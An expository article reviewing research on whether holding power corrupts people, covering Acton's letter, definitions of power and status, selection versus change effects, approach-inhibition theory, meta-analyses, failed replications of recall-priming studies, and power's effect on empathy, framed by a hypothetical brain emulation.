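# How holding power and a lasting advantage over others affects human character

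## What is meant by power, and by saying that it corrupts?

Psychologists, historians and political scientists have long studied whether people who hold power come to care less about others, take more risks or keep fewer rules. A central question is whether a person of ordinary character would keep that character after receiving a large and lasting advantage over everyone else. This is hard to answer from history because many of the rulers who behaved monstrously had fought their way to the top, and people who do that may not have had ordinary characters to begin with. Laboratory studies do use ordinary people, but they give them only a small and brief advantage.

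The question of whether power corrupts is clearest in a hypothetical case, that of a human brain emulation. An emulation is a computer model of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has yet built one of a human being. Its speed factor is the amount of time it experiences per unit of calendar time. At a speed factor of 100, an emulation would have a hundred days to think and work for every day that passed for the people around it. It could start out with a decent person's character, and its advantage might last for years. Whether it would become corrupt, as some powerful people do, depends partly on what "power" and "corrupt" mean, and people use both words loosely.

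### Lord Acton's remark

The best-known sentence on the subject comes from a quarrel over a book review. Mandell Creighton, an Anglican clergyman, had written a history of the papacy, and the Catholic historian Lord Acton criticised it in a journal that Creighton edited. *Power and corruption*, published in First Things, recounts that Creighton printed the review and objected in private. Acton replied from Cannes on 5 April 1887, in a letter that opens the *Acton-Creighton Correspondence*.

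As Acton understood him, Creighton wanted historians to presume that popes and kings had done no wrong. Acton wanted them to presume the opposite, and more strongly the greater the ruler's power, because historians must hold rulers responsible when courts do not. He wrote "Power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely" to support this rule for judging the dead. He described power's corrupting effect as a tendency and did not explain how it happens.

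He made two separate claims in his next sentence, which gets less attention. The first is that great men are "almost always bad men", even when they have only influence. The second is that authority corrupts them and makes them worse.

Creighton replied four days later and conceded a good deal. He accepted that men in power nearly always have lower morals than the mass of people. But he saw them as men like himself, "sorely tempted by the possession of power", who acted on behalf of institutions, and he thought that wrongdoing on an institution's behalf troubles the conscience less. Acton and Creighton therefore agreed that the powerful behave worse than others. They disagreed about how harshly to judge them and about why they behave worse, a question psychologists have since studied.

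### Power and its neighbours

Keltner, Gruenfeld and Anderson (2003), whose work shaped most later research, define power as a person's relative capacity to change other people's states by giving or withholding resources or by punishing them. Power in this sense always holds between particular people and depends on what they value. *Social Hierarchy* (Magee and Galinsky, 2008) gives the example of a manager who picks the staff for a prestigious project. The manager has power only over employees who want to be on the project, and has less power over them if they can get the same thing elsewhere.

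Several other things tend to travel with power, and each can turn up alone.

- **Status** is the respect that others grant a person. A retired scientist whom a whole field admires, but who no longer controls a job or a grant, has status without power. A clerk who can hold up a stranger's paperwork has power without much status. The combination seems to be a bad one: researchers found that people in roles with power but no status tend to demean others, according to the Kellogg School's *Power corrupts, especially when it lacks status* (2011).
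- **Authority** is power that comes from an institutional role, as Psych Safety's *Power, Approach, and Inhibition* explains in summarising the 2003 theory. A blackmailer has power and no authority. An honorary president who chairs the dinner and decides nothing has kept the role and lost the power.
- **Dominance** is behaviour aimed at gaining power, often by acting assertively and confidently. The newcomer to a committee who interrupts everybody and issues orders that nobody follows is dominant, and that is all.
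- **Wealth** is the possession of money and other goods that a person can exchange. Markus and Ridgeway (2022), in *The Significance of Status*, credit the sociologist Max Weber with separating it from both power and status. A hermit with a full bank account and no dealings with anyone has wealth and none of the rest.

Sturm and Antonakis (2015), in *Interpersonal Power*, think a definition based on resources is too narrow, because charismatic leaders can move followers to whom they give nothing tangible. They define power as having the discretion and the means to enforce one's will over others asymmetrically. Tost (2015), in *When, why, and how do powerholders "feel the power"?*, replies that the two definitions are equivalent if "resources" includes approval, affection and information. Someone can persuade others without controlling any of these resources, but needs such control to get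 their way with people who remain unpersuaded. Tost's version seems more useful for the case of the emulation, because it distinguishes speed from power. A mind that thinks a hundred times faster than its neighbours has no power over them until its speed gives it control of something they want or fear.

Most human power also depends on the people subject to it. Keltner, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *A Reciprocal Influence Model of Social Power*, argue that groups grant power to members who advance the group's interests, and then restrain them through gossip, reputation and the threat of alliances. Managers and presidents are subject to these restraints, so findings about managers should be applied cautiously to someone whose advantage nobody could take back.

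### Having power and feeling powerful

A person's sense of power is how powerful they feel, which can differ from how much power they have. Researchers measure it with a questionnaire called the Personal Sense of Power Scale. *It's All About Power* reports five studies of a German version, in which people's scores stayed highly stable over 6 and 12 weeks. Some people may therefore feel powerful across many situations, whatever position they hold.

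People can also hold powerful positions and feel powerless, and Tost cites research on such people. In an experiment Tost ran with a colleague, giving people control affected their behaviour differently from making them feel powerful. Tost also expects the conscious sense of power to bring a sense of responsibility, which would make power holders more responsive to others. If so, studies using some common laboratory methods may have missed good effects of power.

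This matters because much of the evidence comes from experiments that change only how powerful people feel. Magee and Galinsky acknowledge that their review relies heavily on the assumption that laboratory methods reflect how power operates in organisations. This is a reasonable working assumption, but any claim about chief executives drawn from laboratory findings about students depends on it.

### Three explanations of one bribe

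"Power corrupts" can mean that power changes people, that it draws the wrong people, or that it lets people do what they already wanted to. Suppose a town promotes a filing clerk, Ruth, to run its building-permit office, and two years later she is taking money from developers.

Perhaps the job changed Ruth. A change effect is a difference in conduct that holding power causes in the same person, here by altering what she wants or will let herself do. In that case, as a clerk she would have refused the money even with no chance of discovery, but two years of developers flattering her and waiting on her decisions wore down her willingness to refuse. Galinsky, Gruenfeld and Magee (2003) call this sort of process power's "metamorphic effects" in *From power to action*.

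Or perhaps Ruth was already crooked and applied for the post for the money. That would be a selection effect, a difference that arises because certain kinds of people seek or win power. Sturm and Antonakis trace this concern to Plato, who wanted to keep out of office anyone likely to use it for private ends. They complain that much of the research done outside laboratories still fails to rule out selection effects.

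The remaining possibility is an opportunity effect, a difference that arises because power lets people do what they already wanted to do. Ruth would always have taken a safe bribe, but nobody offered her one when she was a filing clerk. She did not seek the post for the money, and it did not change her, but it brought her offers. *How Power Affects People* (Guinote, 2017) describes a long tradition of treating power in roughly this way, as the freedom to act at will, but argues that power also changes motivation and thinking.

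On the day an auditor opens Ruth's desk, the three stories look identical. Other observations would separate them:

- Someone offers Ruth safe money while she is still a clerk. If she refuses, both selection and opportunity look doubtful. If she accepts, she needed no changing.
- The town fills the post by lottery among its clerks. If bribery falls, selection was doing some of the work. If it stays the same, the lottery leaves change and opportunity tied.
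- The offers stay constant and an observer watches what Ruth does over time, and elsewhere in her life. Opportunity predicts that she takes the first safe offer and otherwise behaves as she always did. Change predicts that she slides, and that the slide spreads to things the job gave her no new chance to do, such as bullying waiters or cheating at cards.

The last of these tests is weaker than it looks. Ruth might take more in her second year because she has learnt that nobody audits the office, in which case the explanation would still be opportunity.

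Ruth is corrupt in the legal sense whichever story is true, because the law defines corruption as the abuse of office for private gain. In the psychological sense, corruption is a change for the worse in how a power holder treats others or follows rules. Ruth's conduct got worse whether the job changed her or merely brought her the offers, but her character got worse only if the job changed her.

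The question is about a person of ordinary character, so it rules out selection as an explanation. Evidence about politicians and tycoons therefore needs careful handling, because they competed for their positions and may not have been ordinary to begin with. Opportunity is still a possible explanation, since plenty of ordinary people may have wishes that only a lack of power keeps them from acting on. If such a person gained a lasting advantage and acted on those wishes, one could say that their character hadn't changed, though the outcome would be no better for everyone else.

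### How researchers study power

The most convenient method is recall priming. Participants are randomly assigned to write about a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them, and then do another task. Random assignment means that selection cannot explain a difference between the groups. Participants also gain no real control, so in most designs a difference in opportunity cannot explain it either. That leaves the feeling or the idea of power as the explanation. The drawback is that the method does not test the effect of actually having power. Sturm and Antonakis add that many experiments on power invite demand effects, meaning that participants guess what the researcher expects and act accordingly. Some recall-priming results have also failed to replicate.

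In role assignment, people receive real but modest control over others' pay or tasks, and chance can again decide who gets it. Guinote describes an experiment in which participants assessed applicants for an internship. The researchers told one group that their assessments would count for 30% of the final decision, and told the other group that theirs would count for nothing. In other studies, a "manager" draws a fixed wage and rates the work of "subordinates", whose pay depends on the ratings. But a manager can do things that a subordinate cannot, so the role may have made a stingy manager less generous, or may only have given them the opportunity to act on stinginess they already had. To tell which, the experimenter has to measure something that both were equally free to do, such as misreporting a private dice roll for money.

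Economic games can show the effect of opportunity more directly. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum of money and the other gets whatever is left. The ultimatum game is the same, except that the second player may refuse the offer, and then neither gets anything. Someone who offers half in the ultimatum game and a tenth in the dictator game need not have changed between the two, because the larger offer was at least partly due to caution rather than generosity.

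Surveys of managers can study people who have held real power for years. Cislak and colleagues (2018) surveyed 557 employees at various levels and distinguished power over others from personal control, meaning control over one's own affairs. The two differed in how they linked a high position to exploitativeness and aggressiveness, so a survey that records only rank may combine opposing effects. A bigger problem is that exploitative people may win more promotions, and a single survey cannot show whether the rank or the trait came first.

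Elections offer a partial way around this problem. Candidates who barely win should closely resemble candidates who barely lose, so following both groups comes close to studying a lottery for real office. Both groups sought office, however, so the results apply to people who run for election rather than to people in general. Winning also brings new opportunities and pressures, so researchers can't separate a change in the person from a change in opportunity unless they find conduct that was equally open to the losers.

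Most experiments on power last under an hour. The participants know that their power will end and that they will probably never see their "subordinates" again. They have no time to gather flatterers, get used to deference or start dreading the loss of the position. Guinote judges that the various experimental methods generally have similar effects. That agreement is some reassurance about the findings on brief power, but it is not evidence about the effects of holding power for years.

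### How large is an effect?

Researchers often express the gap between two groups as an effect size called *d*:

*d* = (average of the high-power group − average of the low-power group) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around their group's average. If it is 10 points on a test of risk-taking, and the high-power group averages 52 while the low-power group averages 50, then *d* is 0.2, which researchers conventionally call small.

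With *d* = 0.2, a randomly chosen member of the high-power group scores above a randomly chosen member of the low-power group about 56% of the time, compared with 50% if the groups did not differ. At *d* = 0.5 the figure is about 64%, and at 0.8 about 71%. These figures assume bell-shaped scores with the same spread in both groups. Some researchers report a correlation, *r*, instead. For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.2 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.1.

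A small effect can matter at the extremes. If 23 in 1,000 people without power reach a certain level of recklessness, and power makes everyone more reckless by 0.2 standard deviations, then about 36 in 1,000 people with power will reach it, over half as many again. That increase matters to a country with thousands of officials, but it is much less useful to someone deciding whether to trust one particular official or emulation. We also can't tell from an effect of 0.2 after twenty minutes whether it would grow with every year in power, level off, or vanish once the novelty has gone.

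## How does the approach-inhibition theory explain what power does to people?

Whether a small effect of brief power would grow over the years depends on what causes the effect. Most researchers have worked from the approach-inhibition theory, which Keltner and colleagues published in 2003. It builds on two motivational systems that psychologists had already described. The approach system responds to rewards and opportunities with action and positive feeling. The inhibition system responds to threat by interrupting what a person is doing and making them watchful, anxious and restrained. Keltner and colleagues proposed that having power engages the approach system and that lacking it engages the inhibition system.

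### From surroundings to conduct

The theory starts with a powerful person's surroundings rather than their character. People who control what others want have more rewards within reach, such as money, praise and willing help. Others also get in their way less, because crossing a powerful person is risky. These rewards and freedoms activate the approach system, as any promising situation would. People without power have fewer resources, and others can punish them or block their plans. They therefore have good reason to stay alert, which keeps the inhibition system active.

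Suppose a hospital puts a nurse, Daniel, in charge of his ward's rota, so that his colleagues depend on him for their weekends off. Keltner and colleagues derived twelve propositions from the theory, and from these we can make specific predictions about Daniel and the people around him.

The theory predicts that Daniel will feel cheerful more often and show it more, while his colleagues will feel and show more worry. He should become more sensitive to rewards, and they should become more sensitive to threats and punishment. He should also start to see his colleagues in terms of what they can do for him, and they should start to see themselves the same way. For example, a nurse who knows Daniel hates complaints will think about how much trouble she is causing him.

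The theory also predicts that power makes people think about others more automatically. In a working-paper version from 2000, Keltner and colleagues attributed "snap judgments" to the powerful and "deliberative reasoning" to people with less power. Daniel may decide that a colleague is lazy after she arrives late once, while she spends an evening working out why he gave her three night shifts.

The theory predicts that Daniel will go after what he wants more readily, while his colleagues hold back. He will also behave more consistently from one occasion to the next, and more often in socially inappropriate ways. This last prediction is the closest to Acton's claim, and it follows fairly naturally from the others. The loosened restraint that lets Daniel speak up in meetings also lets him interrupt, tease and make passes at people. He can do this without wishing anyone harm, because he is thinking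 about what he might gain rather than how others are taking it, and he doesn't stop to reflect.

The theory therefore combines a change effect with something close to an opportunity effect. Power has changed how Daniel thinks if he comes to see his colleagues as means to his ends. But if he always wanted to tell crude jokes at work and has just stopped holding back, power has let him act on a wish he already had. Sturm and Antonakis find both ideas in the wider research, where power seems both to transform people and to free them to express themselves.

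Keltner and colleagues expected some conditions to alter these effects. One is how stable the power relation is. If his manager might take the rota away next month, Daniel faces a threat, and his inhibition system becomes active again. Accountability, meaning that he has to explain his choices to someone who can impose consequences, should restrain him in a similar way. Individual differences matter because people who stop holding back will act on different desires. Keltner and colleagues also expected the effects to differ between cultures.

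None of the theory's twelve propositions mentions how long a person has held power. The effects depend on rewards continuing and threats remaining absent, so they should last as long as those conditions do. The theory gives no reason to expect the effects to build up year by year, and it doesn't settle whether people get used to the rewards. It does imply that the effects would be close to full strength in someone who had a secure advantage and couldn't be held accountable.

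### How large and how consistent are the effects?

*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (Sabey, Shanklin and colleagues, 2025) is the first meta-analysis of the theory's predictions. It combines 1,712 effect sizes from 813 independent samples, with 269,534 participants, to estimate average effects. The researchers tested whether power goes with more attention to rewards, more automatic thinking, more positive feeling and less inhibited behaviour, and with less of the opposites. They concluded that the evidence supports the theory well.

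They also found that power is linked more closely to approach (an appetite for rewards and action) than to reduced inhibition (a loss of caution). Power can also affect behaviour indirectly, through attention, thinking or feeling, and these indirect effects came mostly through feeling. Tyler Sabey, who led the work, said in the W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* that researchers had commonly treated power as more of a cognitive matter. If power acts mainly through feeling, a powerful person who takes a reckless decision may be in too good a mood to worry, and explaining the risks more clearly may not help much.

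That inference needs some caution. An indirect effect statistically divides an association into parts, which cannot by itself show that the feeling came before the behaviour. The feeling may instead follow the behaviour, since someone who speaks up and gets their way will probably feel good afterwards.

Wei and Jiao (2025), in *The behavioral theory of approach-inhibition of power*, pooled 245 samples from 154 papers and looked only at behaviour. After correcting for measurement error, they found that power correlated at 0.20 with approach behaviour and at −0.14 with inhibition behaviour. For two groups of equal size, a correlation of 0.20 corresponds to a *d* of about 0.42, so a randomly chosen powerful person would show more approach behaviour than a randomly chosen powerless one about 62% of the time.

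Approach behaviour includes both admirable and harmful conduct, and power was positively correlated with both to nearly the same degree. The correlation was 0.21 for conduct such as speaking up, innovating and sharing knowledge, and 0.19 for conduct such as dishonesty, aggression and self-serving behaviour. On this evidence, an organisation that gives someone power can expect both more initiative and more misconduct.

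Sabey draws the stronger conclusion that power enhances what would normally be there. "Power is like caffeine," he told the W. P. Carey School of Business, and he advises companies to choose decent people because power will bring out their decency. This would be good news for an ordinary person with a large advantage, but average effects cannot establish it. Average helping and aggression would both rise if power made everyone a little more helpful and a little more aggressive, but they could also both rise if power made kind people kinder and cruel people crueller. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers have to measure character first, then give people power and see whether the gap between kind and cruel people widens.

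The evidence on helping is uncertain. Sabey reports that people with power are more likely to help others, whereas Wei and Jiao found a correlation of −0.07, too uncertain to distinguish from zero, between power and a group of behaviours that included helping, altruism and donating. Because these behaviours show concern for others, Wei and Jiao classed them as a benign form of inhibition. One could as easily class helping as action, and the choice affects whether a generous boss counts for or against the theory. Power had a clearer negative correlation, −0.24, with the other kind of inhibition, which includes silence, withdrawal and compliance.

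The link between power and approach behaviour also varies widely across settings. Wei and Jiao estimate that the true correlation falls between −0.14 and 0.51 in the middle 80% of settings. In about one setting in ten, then, powerful people show noticeably less approach behaviour than others. The theory therefore describes a common tendency, and power's effect on a particular person in a particular post could be several times larger than average, or the opposite of what the theory predicts.

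Publication bias may have inflated all of these averages. If journals prefer studies that find an effect, a meta-analysis of published work will overstate it, and adding more published studies will make the estimate more precise but no less biased. Wei and Jiao included dissertations and conference papers to reduce the problem. They also calculated a fail-safe number, which is the number of missing studies with null results that would make a finding statistically insignificant. By convention, a finding based on *k* samples is safe if this number exceeds 5*k* + 10. Their overall result for approach behaviour rests on 193 samples, so the threshold is 975, and the fail-safe number was 8,620. This is a lenient test, however, because an effect could pass it and still be half the size it appears to be.

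The correlation between feeling powerful and approach behaviour varied with culture, as Keltner and colleagues had expected. Power distance is the degree to which people in a society accept an unequal distribution of power. On the index that Wei and Jiao used, China scores 80 and the United States 40. The correlation rose by about 0.004 for each point on the index, so it would be about 0.16 higher in China than in the United States, which is a large difference when the average correlation is 0.23. But the Chinese and English papers may also have differed in their methods, and a comparison between countries cannot easily separate the effect of those differences from the effect of culture.

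### Holding a position and feeling powerful

The most surprising result in Wei and Jiao's analysis came from separating objective power, which a person holds by virtue of a position, from a person's sense of power. They report these correlations, again corrected for measurement error:

| | Approach behaviour | Inhibition behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Objective power | 0.09 (39 samples) | 0.09 (5 samples) |
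| Sense of power | 0.23 (154 samples) | −0.16 (63 samples) |

Feeling powerful has the effects the theory predicts. Holding a powerful position has a much weaker link with approach behaviour, and it is associated with slightly more inhibition, although the theory predicts less.

Wei and Jiao explain this by splitting the effect of a position into two parts. The indirect part runs through the sense of power: a promotion makes a person feel more powerful, and the feeling reduces inhibition. The direct part is whatever remains. The two add up to the total:

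total effect = indirect effect + direct effect

In their model, the total effect of position on inhibition was 0.08 and the indirect effect, through feeling powerful, was −0.09, which leaves a direct effect of about 0.17. So a promotion would reduce inhibition to the extent that it made people feel powerful, but would otherwise increase it. For approach behaviour, the total and indirect effects were both about 0.09, so position affected it almost entirely through the feeling of power.

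Wei and Jiao suggest that some people hold power without realising it, so they may feel powerless despite their rank, and their inhibition system stays engaged. That could be right, but a high position also brings duties, scrutiny and a reputation to lose, any of which might make a person more careful. Wei and Jiao also count helping as inhibition, so some of these "inhibited" managers may just have been considerate.

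The result is also fragile. It rests on only five samples, and its fail-safe number was 15, below the conventional threshold of 35 for that many samples, so a small number of unpublished studies could overturn it.

The two rows of the table are also harder to compare because they differ in method as well as in the kind of power. Wei and Jiao counted job rank and indicators such as a chief executive's tenure or the concentration of a firm's ownership as objective power, and questionnaires, recall priming and role-playing as sense of power. A crude indicator such as board size will correlate weakly with almost any behaviour. A questionnaire that asks people both how powerful they feel and how often they speak up may produce a correlation partly because some people describe themselves favourably in all their answers.

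Objective power and sense of power correlated at 0.42, so position accounts for about 18% of the variation in how powerful people feel. If the feeling of power is what changes people, someone with an enormous advantage who never felt powerful might change little, while someone whose modest position felt enormous could come to behave like a tyrant.

### Can writing about power stand in for having it?

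Many of the experiments behind the theory relied on recall priming, a writing task. *Ease of Retrieval Moderates the Effects of Power* (Lammers, Dubois and colleagues, 2017) describes an early success in which people who had written about having power were more likely to move a fan that was blowing cold air in their faces. The task became one of the most common ways to manipulate power, so its reliability affects much of the literature.

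Two psychologists, Burgmer and Englich, reported in 2012 that recalling a time when they had power improved people's golf putting by 0.71 standard deviations. They found a similar improvement at darts after a word puzzle that included words about power. These effects are large, but the estimates were very imprecise, with a plausible range for golf of 0.03 to 1.38.

Cusack, Vezenkova and colleagues (2015), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Burgmer & Englich (2012)*, repeated the golf experiment with 73 students. Some wrote for three minutes about having power over someone, and others wrote about an ordinary interaction from the day before. Each student took eight putts from 150 centimetres. The power group holed 4.25 on average and the control group 4.05. When 70 new students putted from twice the distance, the averages were 2.31 and 1.71, a gap that could easily have arisen by chance.

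The researchers then moved their experiments online, where no experimenter could influence the results. They asked 149 people to trace a shape while seeing their movements mirrored. Both groups stayed inside the lines 44% of the time. Another 312 people did the same tracing task after a word search. For some of them, the word search included words such as "boss" and "authority". Power again made no clear difference. Across all four experiments, the effect size (*d*) was 0.09, with a plausible range from −0.07 to 0.22. Adding the original results raised it to 0.19.

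Power may not improve motor skill, or the writing task may not make people feel powerful. In the first golf experiment, independent readers rated the power essays far higher for power than the control essays, so the students had followed their instructions. But the students' own ratings of how much in charge they had felt during the episode barely differed, averaging 3.53 out of 5 in the power group and 3.27 in the control group. In the second golf experiment and the first tracing experiment, the power group did report having felt more in charge, but still did not perform reliably better. The claim that power improves motor skill therefore looks doubtful even when the writing task works as intended.

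The online experiments exposed another weakness. About 14% of the people who completed the first tracing experiment already knew the writing task. Eleven of those who remained after earlier exclusions guessed what the researchers were testing, and ten of them were in the power group. Cusack and colleagues removed these eleven from the analysis, but studies without such checks would have kept them. This gives some support to Sturm and Antonakis's worry that participants in power experiments act as they think the researcher expects.

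Mayiwar and Lai (2019), in *Replication of Study 1 in "Differentiating Social and Personal Power"*, tested effects more central to the theory than motor skill. The original 2009 experiment, with 113 participants, separated social power (influence over others) from personal power (freedom from others' influence). It seemed to show that both kinds increase approach tendencies but have opposite effects on stereotyping. Mayiwar and Lai repeated the experiment with 295 people and found no effect on approach. People who recalled social power did stereotype less than people who recalled personal power, but neither group differed reliably from the control group.

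The original team disagreed with this reading in their reply, *Social and Personal Power*, and pointed out that the two kinds of power had again produced similar levels of approach. They attributed the lack of any difference from the control group to a change in the instructions, and the weaker results on stereotyping to an unreliable measure. Both explanations are possible. But the comparison with the control group matters more for the approach-inhibition theory, because the two kinds of power would also produce similar levels of approach if neither had any effect.

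Lammers and colleagues defended the recall task more generally, arguing that it works when the memory comes easily. People who struggle to remember having power may conclude that they are not very powerful, so the task could backfire. In three experiments, participants recalled having or lacking power, answered a question about something else, and then rated how easy the recall had been.

In one of these experiments, 100 participants rated on a seven-point scale how acceptable it would be to break the speed limit when late for an appointment. Among people who found the recall easy, those who had recalled power rated speeding 1.34 points more acceptable than those who had recalled powerlessness. Among people who found it hard, those who had recalled power rated speeding 0.70 points less acceptable, though this difference could have been chance. An experiment on how quickly people would obey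 a landlord's request to move out found a similar pattern. So did one on confidence, except that hard recall removed the effect instead of reversing it.

These results may explain some failed replications, but they also cast doubt on the method. Averaged over all participants, recalling power affected confidence but had no reliable effect on attitudes to speeding or obedience to the landlord. Two of these three experiments would therefore have counted as failures if the researchers had not asked about ease of recall.

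Ease of recall could also reflect real experience of power, because people who often hold power have more episodes to choose from. To address this, Lammers and colleagues ran a fourth experiment in which they randomly assigned people to recall either two episodes or eight. They report that ease mattered here too. Random assignment deals with the objection about experience, but people asked for eight episodes also spent more than twice as long on the task, and about a fifth of them did not find all eight.

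Most of these comparisons set people who recalled having power against people who recalled being powerless, so it is hard to tell which memory caused the difference. In the confidence experiment, a group that recalled neither scored roughly midway between the two, which suggests that feeling powerless lowered confidence about as much as feeling powerful raised it. About half of an effect attributed to power may therefore come from powerlessness.

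A result that depends on recall priming alone deserves little weight until someone has repeated it with a large sample, a neutral control group and a plan registered in advance. The approach-inhibition theory has broader support, from role assignment and surveys as well as recall priming. But surveys are subject to the selection problem, and there is less good evidence that power causes these changes in ordinary people, and over more than an hour, than readers might expect from a total of 269,534 participants.

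### Rival explanations

Other theories account for many of the same findings without giving rewards and good feeling such a central place. Guinote reviews the main ones.

Susan Fiske's 1993 theory of power as control holds that people pay close attention to those they depend on, because they need to predict what those people will do. Power holders depend less on their subordinates, so they have less reason to study them. They may also be too busy to pay attention, or have dominant personalities and not want to. This theory can explain why power holders overlook subordinates without invoking an approach system.

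Smith and Trope proposed in 2006 that power makes other people feel more distant, and that this distance makes thinking more abstract, so powerful people focus on the gist of a matter rather than its details. Abstract thinking differs from the snap judgments described in the approach-inhibition theory, because a person who thinks abstractly may understand the main point better than someone absorbed in details.

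Guinote proposed in her situated focus theory in 2007 that power helps people concentrate on whatever goal matters in the situation and ignore the rest. In 2017 she extended this into the view that power intensifies wanting and the pursuit of goals. She accepts that power activates the approach system but doubts that this mainly means pleasure or a search for rewards. She argues that powerful people's goals come more often from their roles or lasting inclinations than from a taste for food, sex or comfort.

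The theories predict that different things would change a powerful person's behaviour. Suppose a colleague whose father is dying asks Daniel for different shifts, and Daniel barely takes in the request.

| Theory | Why Daniel overlooks her | What should make him pay attention |
|---|---|---|
| Keltner and colleagues: approach and inhibition | He is thinking about his own rewards and judges quickly | A threat to his position, or having to justify the rota to his manager |
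| Fiske: power as control | He does not depend on her, or has too much to do | Needing her cooperation, or having more time |
| Smith and Trope: social distance | He thinks about staffing as a whole and misses the individual case | Something that makes her feel closer to him |
| Guinote: goal pursuit | Her request has nothing to do with the goal he is pursuing | Making the welfare of the staff part of his goal |

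All four explanations could be partly right, since Daniel may be busy, distant and pleased with himself at once. But Sabey and colleagues found that power's indirect effects occur largely through feelings, which favours Keltner and colleagues' theory over those that treat attention or abstract thinking as the main cause. The finding is a problem for Guinote's theory but doesn't refute it, because a person who is chasing an important goal and expects to reach it will probably report feeling good, even if the feeling is not what drives them.

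Guinote disagrees more sharply with Keltner and colleagues about consistency. Keltner and colleagues proposed in 2003 that power makes a person's social behaviour more consistent. Guinote sees power holders as more flexible than others usually assume, because they respond so strongly to the goal of the moment. One could test this by following the same people through tasks with different goals, such as winning a negotiation and then training a newcomer. If power makes people consistent, someone who is domineering in the negotiation should also be domineering in the training, but if Guinote is right, the same person might train the newcomer patiently.

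The answer affects how well a person's good character predicts what they will do after gaining a large advantage. If power makes people more consistently themselves, their earlier character is a fairly good guide. If power mainly strengthens the goal at hand, their behavior depends largely on which goals the position keeps in front of them. A kind person who spent years pursuing one urgent project could then neglect or harm a great many people, even while being as kind as before whenever they noticed them.

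## Does power make people less attentive to others?

The word "empathy" covers at least four things. If Daniel does nothing for the colleague whose father is dying, most people will say he lacks empathy, but he could be failing at any one of the four while managing the rest.

He may not realise that she has no idea how far ahead he plans the shifts. This is a failure of perspective taking, which means working out what another person sees, knows or wants. He may mistake the fear in her voice for annoyance. He may recognise the fear and feel nothing himself. Or he may feel sorry for her and still leave the rota as it is.

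A successful con man reads people well but doesn't care what happens to them. A surgeon may do a great deal for her patients even though she has trained herself not to share their pain. Reading people, caring about them and sharing their pain can easily occur separately, so an experiment on one is weak evidence about the others.

### Taking another person's perspective

*Power and Perspectives Not Taken* (Galinsky, Magee and colleagues, 2006) reports the best-known experiment on power and perspective taking. The researchers used recall priming to make some participants feel powerful and others powerless, then asked them to draw a capital E on their own foreheads. An E that reads correctly from the drawer's point of view looks backwards to anyone facing them. In the high-power group, 33% drew it this way, compared with 12% of the low-power group.

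The researchers concluded that power makes people less inclined to spontaneously adopt someone else's visual perspective. The task shows only which point of view a person takes unprompted, and someone who drew the E to read correctly from their own side could presumably have drawn it the other way if asked. Part of the difference may have come from the low-power group, since people who feel powerless may take extra care over how they look to others.

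Calin-Jageman and Kasprzyk (2017), in *Direct and Conceptual Replications of Galinsky Et Al. (2006) Experiment 1*, repeated the experiment in person and adapted it for online participants in the United States and Britain. Only the American online sample leaned in the predicted direction. They summarised the results with an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome in two groups and equals 1 when the groups do not differ. In the original experiment, the odds of drawing a self-oriented E were about 0.49 in the high-power group (33 to 67) and 0.14 in the low-power group (12 to 88), giving an odds ratio of about 3.6. Across the replications it was 0.85, with a 95% interval from 0.55 to 1.33, or from 0.75 to 1.82 if the other group's odds go on top. Both intervals include 1 and are well below 3.6. Power may still have a small effect on the task, but probably not one as large as the original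 experiment suggested.

Galinsky and colleagues also tested whether people remember that others lack their private knowledge. Their 42 participants imagined a bad meal at a restaurant that a colleague's friend had recommended. The colleague then emailed the friend to say that the restaurant had been "marvelous, just marvelous". The participants knew that this was sarcasm, but the friend had no way of knowing. Participants then rated how sincere the friend would think the message was. The average rating was 3.74 among people who had recalled having power and 4.84 among those who had recalled being powerless. The powerful group seemed to forget that the friend had not been at the dinner. The effect size (*d*) was 0.77, although the plausible range was 0.12 to 1.41.

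Many Labs 3, a large project published in 2016, repeated this second experiment with 2,969 people, most of them students at about twenty sites. The two groups' averages were 3.75 and 3.80, and *d* was 0.03, with a plausible range from −0.04 to 0.10. FORRT, an organisation that promotes reproducible research, lists this as a failed replication in its replication atlas entry on the 2006 paper. The high-power group's average was nearly the same in both experiments. In the original, the low-power group of about twenty students had shown an unusually good grasp of what the friend knew, and this result did not reappear.

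Lammers and colleagues might reply that the writing task works only when the memory comes easily. Many Labs 3 found no stronger effect among people who wrote longer essays, but length is only a rough guide to how easily someone remembered. The replications therefore do not rule out that real power affects perspective taking, but they do mean that neither of these two experiments is good evidence that it does.

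Status may affect attentiveness differently from power. In *Power and Social Information Processing*, a review of research on how power holders see others, Schmid Mast, Khademi and Palese cite evidence that people with high status take others' perspectives more than people with high power do. Status depends on others' respect, so people who want to keep it have to stay aware of what others think, while someone whose power comes from controlling the rota can often do without that knowledge.

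### Reading emotions

According to Schmid Mast and colleagues, a 2015 meta-analysis by Hall, Schmid Mast and Latu found no overall link between power and how accurately people judge others' feelings and traits, though people with power did remember more information about others. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* (2013) reports an average correlation of 0.07 (a *d* of about 0.14) from the then-unpublished meta-analysis, which favours the powerful only slightly. The results differed greatly between studies.

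Such an average is hard to interpret because the studies measured different things. Some looked at job rank or experimentally assigned roles, and others at social class or a dominant personality. On standard tests, people of higher social class judged others more accurately, but social class is not the same as power over others, and better-educated people may just be better at tests. Experiments that raised people's position improved their memory for what others had said. In live conversations, people assigned a higher position were worse at reading their partners, but Hall and her colleagues doubted this result because of problems with the methods.

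In a live conversation, how accurately one person reads another depends on both people. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* cites evidence that powerful people show their feelings more openly. If so, a subordinate will seem better than the boss at reading people, even if the two are equally skilled, because the boss is less guarded. This complicates the experiment, but it is also a real disadvantage of having power, since even a perceptive manager will probably underestimate resentment that staff hide.

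Comparisons between managers and their staff have the opposite problem. Schmid Mast and colleagues note that people who read emotions well are more likely to emerge as leaders, at least if they are extraverts. Managers may therefore be perceptive because that skill helped them become managers, which could hide some loss of attention after promotion.

Experiments avoid that problem, but they contradict each other. Galinsky and colleagues found in 2006 that people who recalled having power were worse than a control group at identifying emotions in photographs of faces. Schmid Mast, Jonas and Hall reported in 2009 that people with power judged others' emotions and thoughts more accurately, partly because they felt respected and proud. *How interpersonal power affects empathic accuracy* suggests that different tests draw on different mental processes, which could explain the conflict. This is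 plausible, because people who do well on one test of accuracy often do no better than average on another. But Schmid Mast and her colleagues also found higher accuracy on tests that used faces, so the kind of test cannot be the whole explanation.

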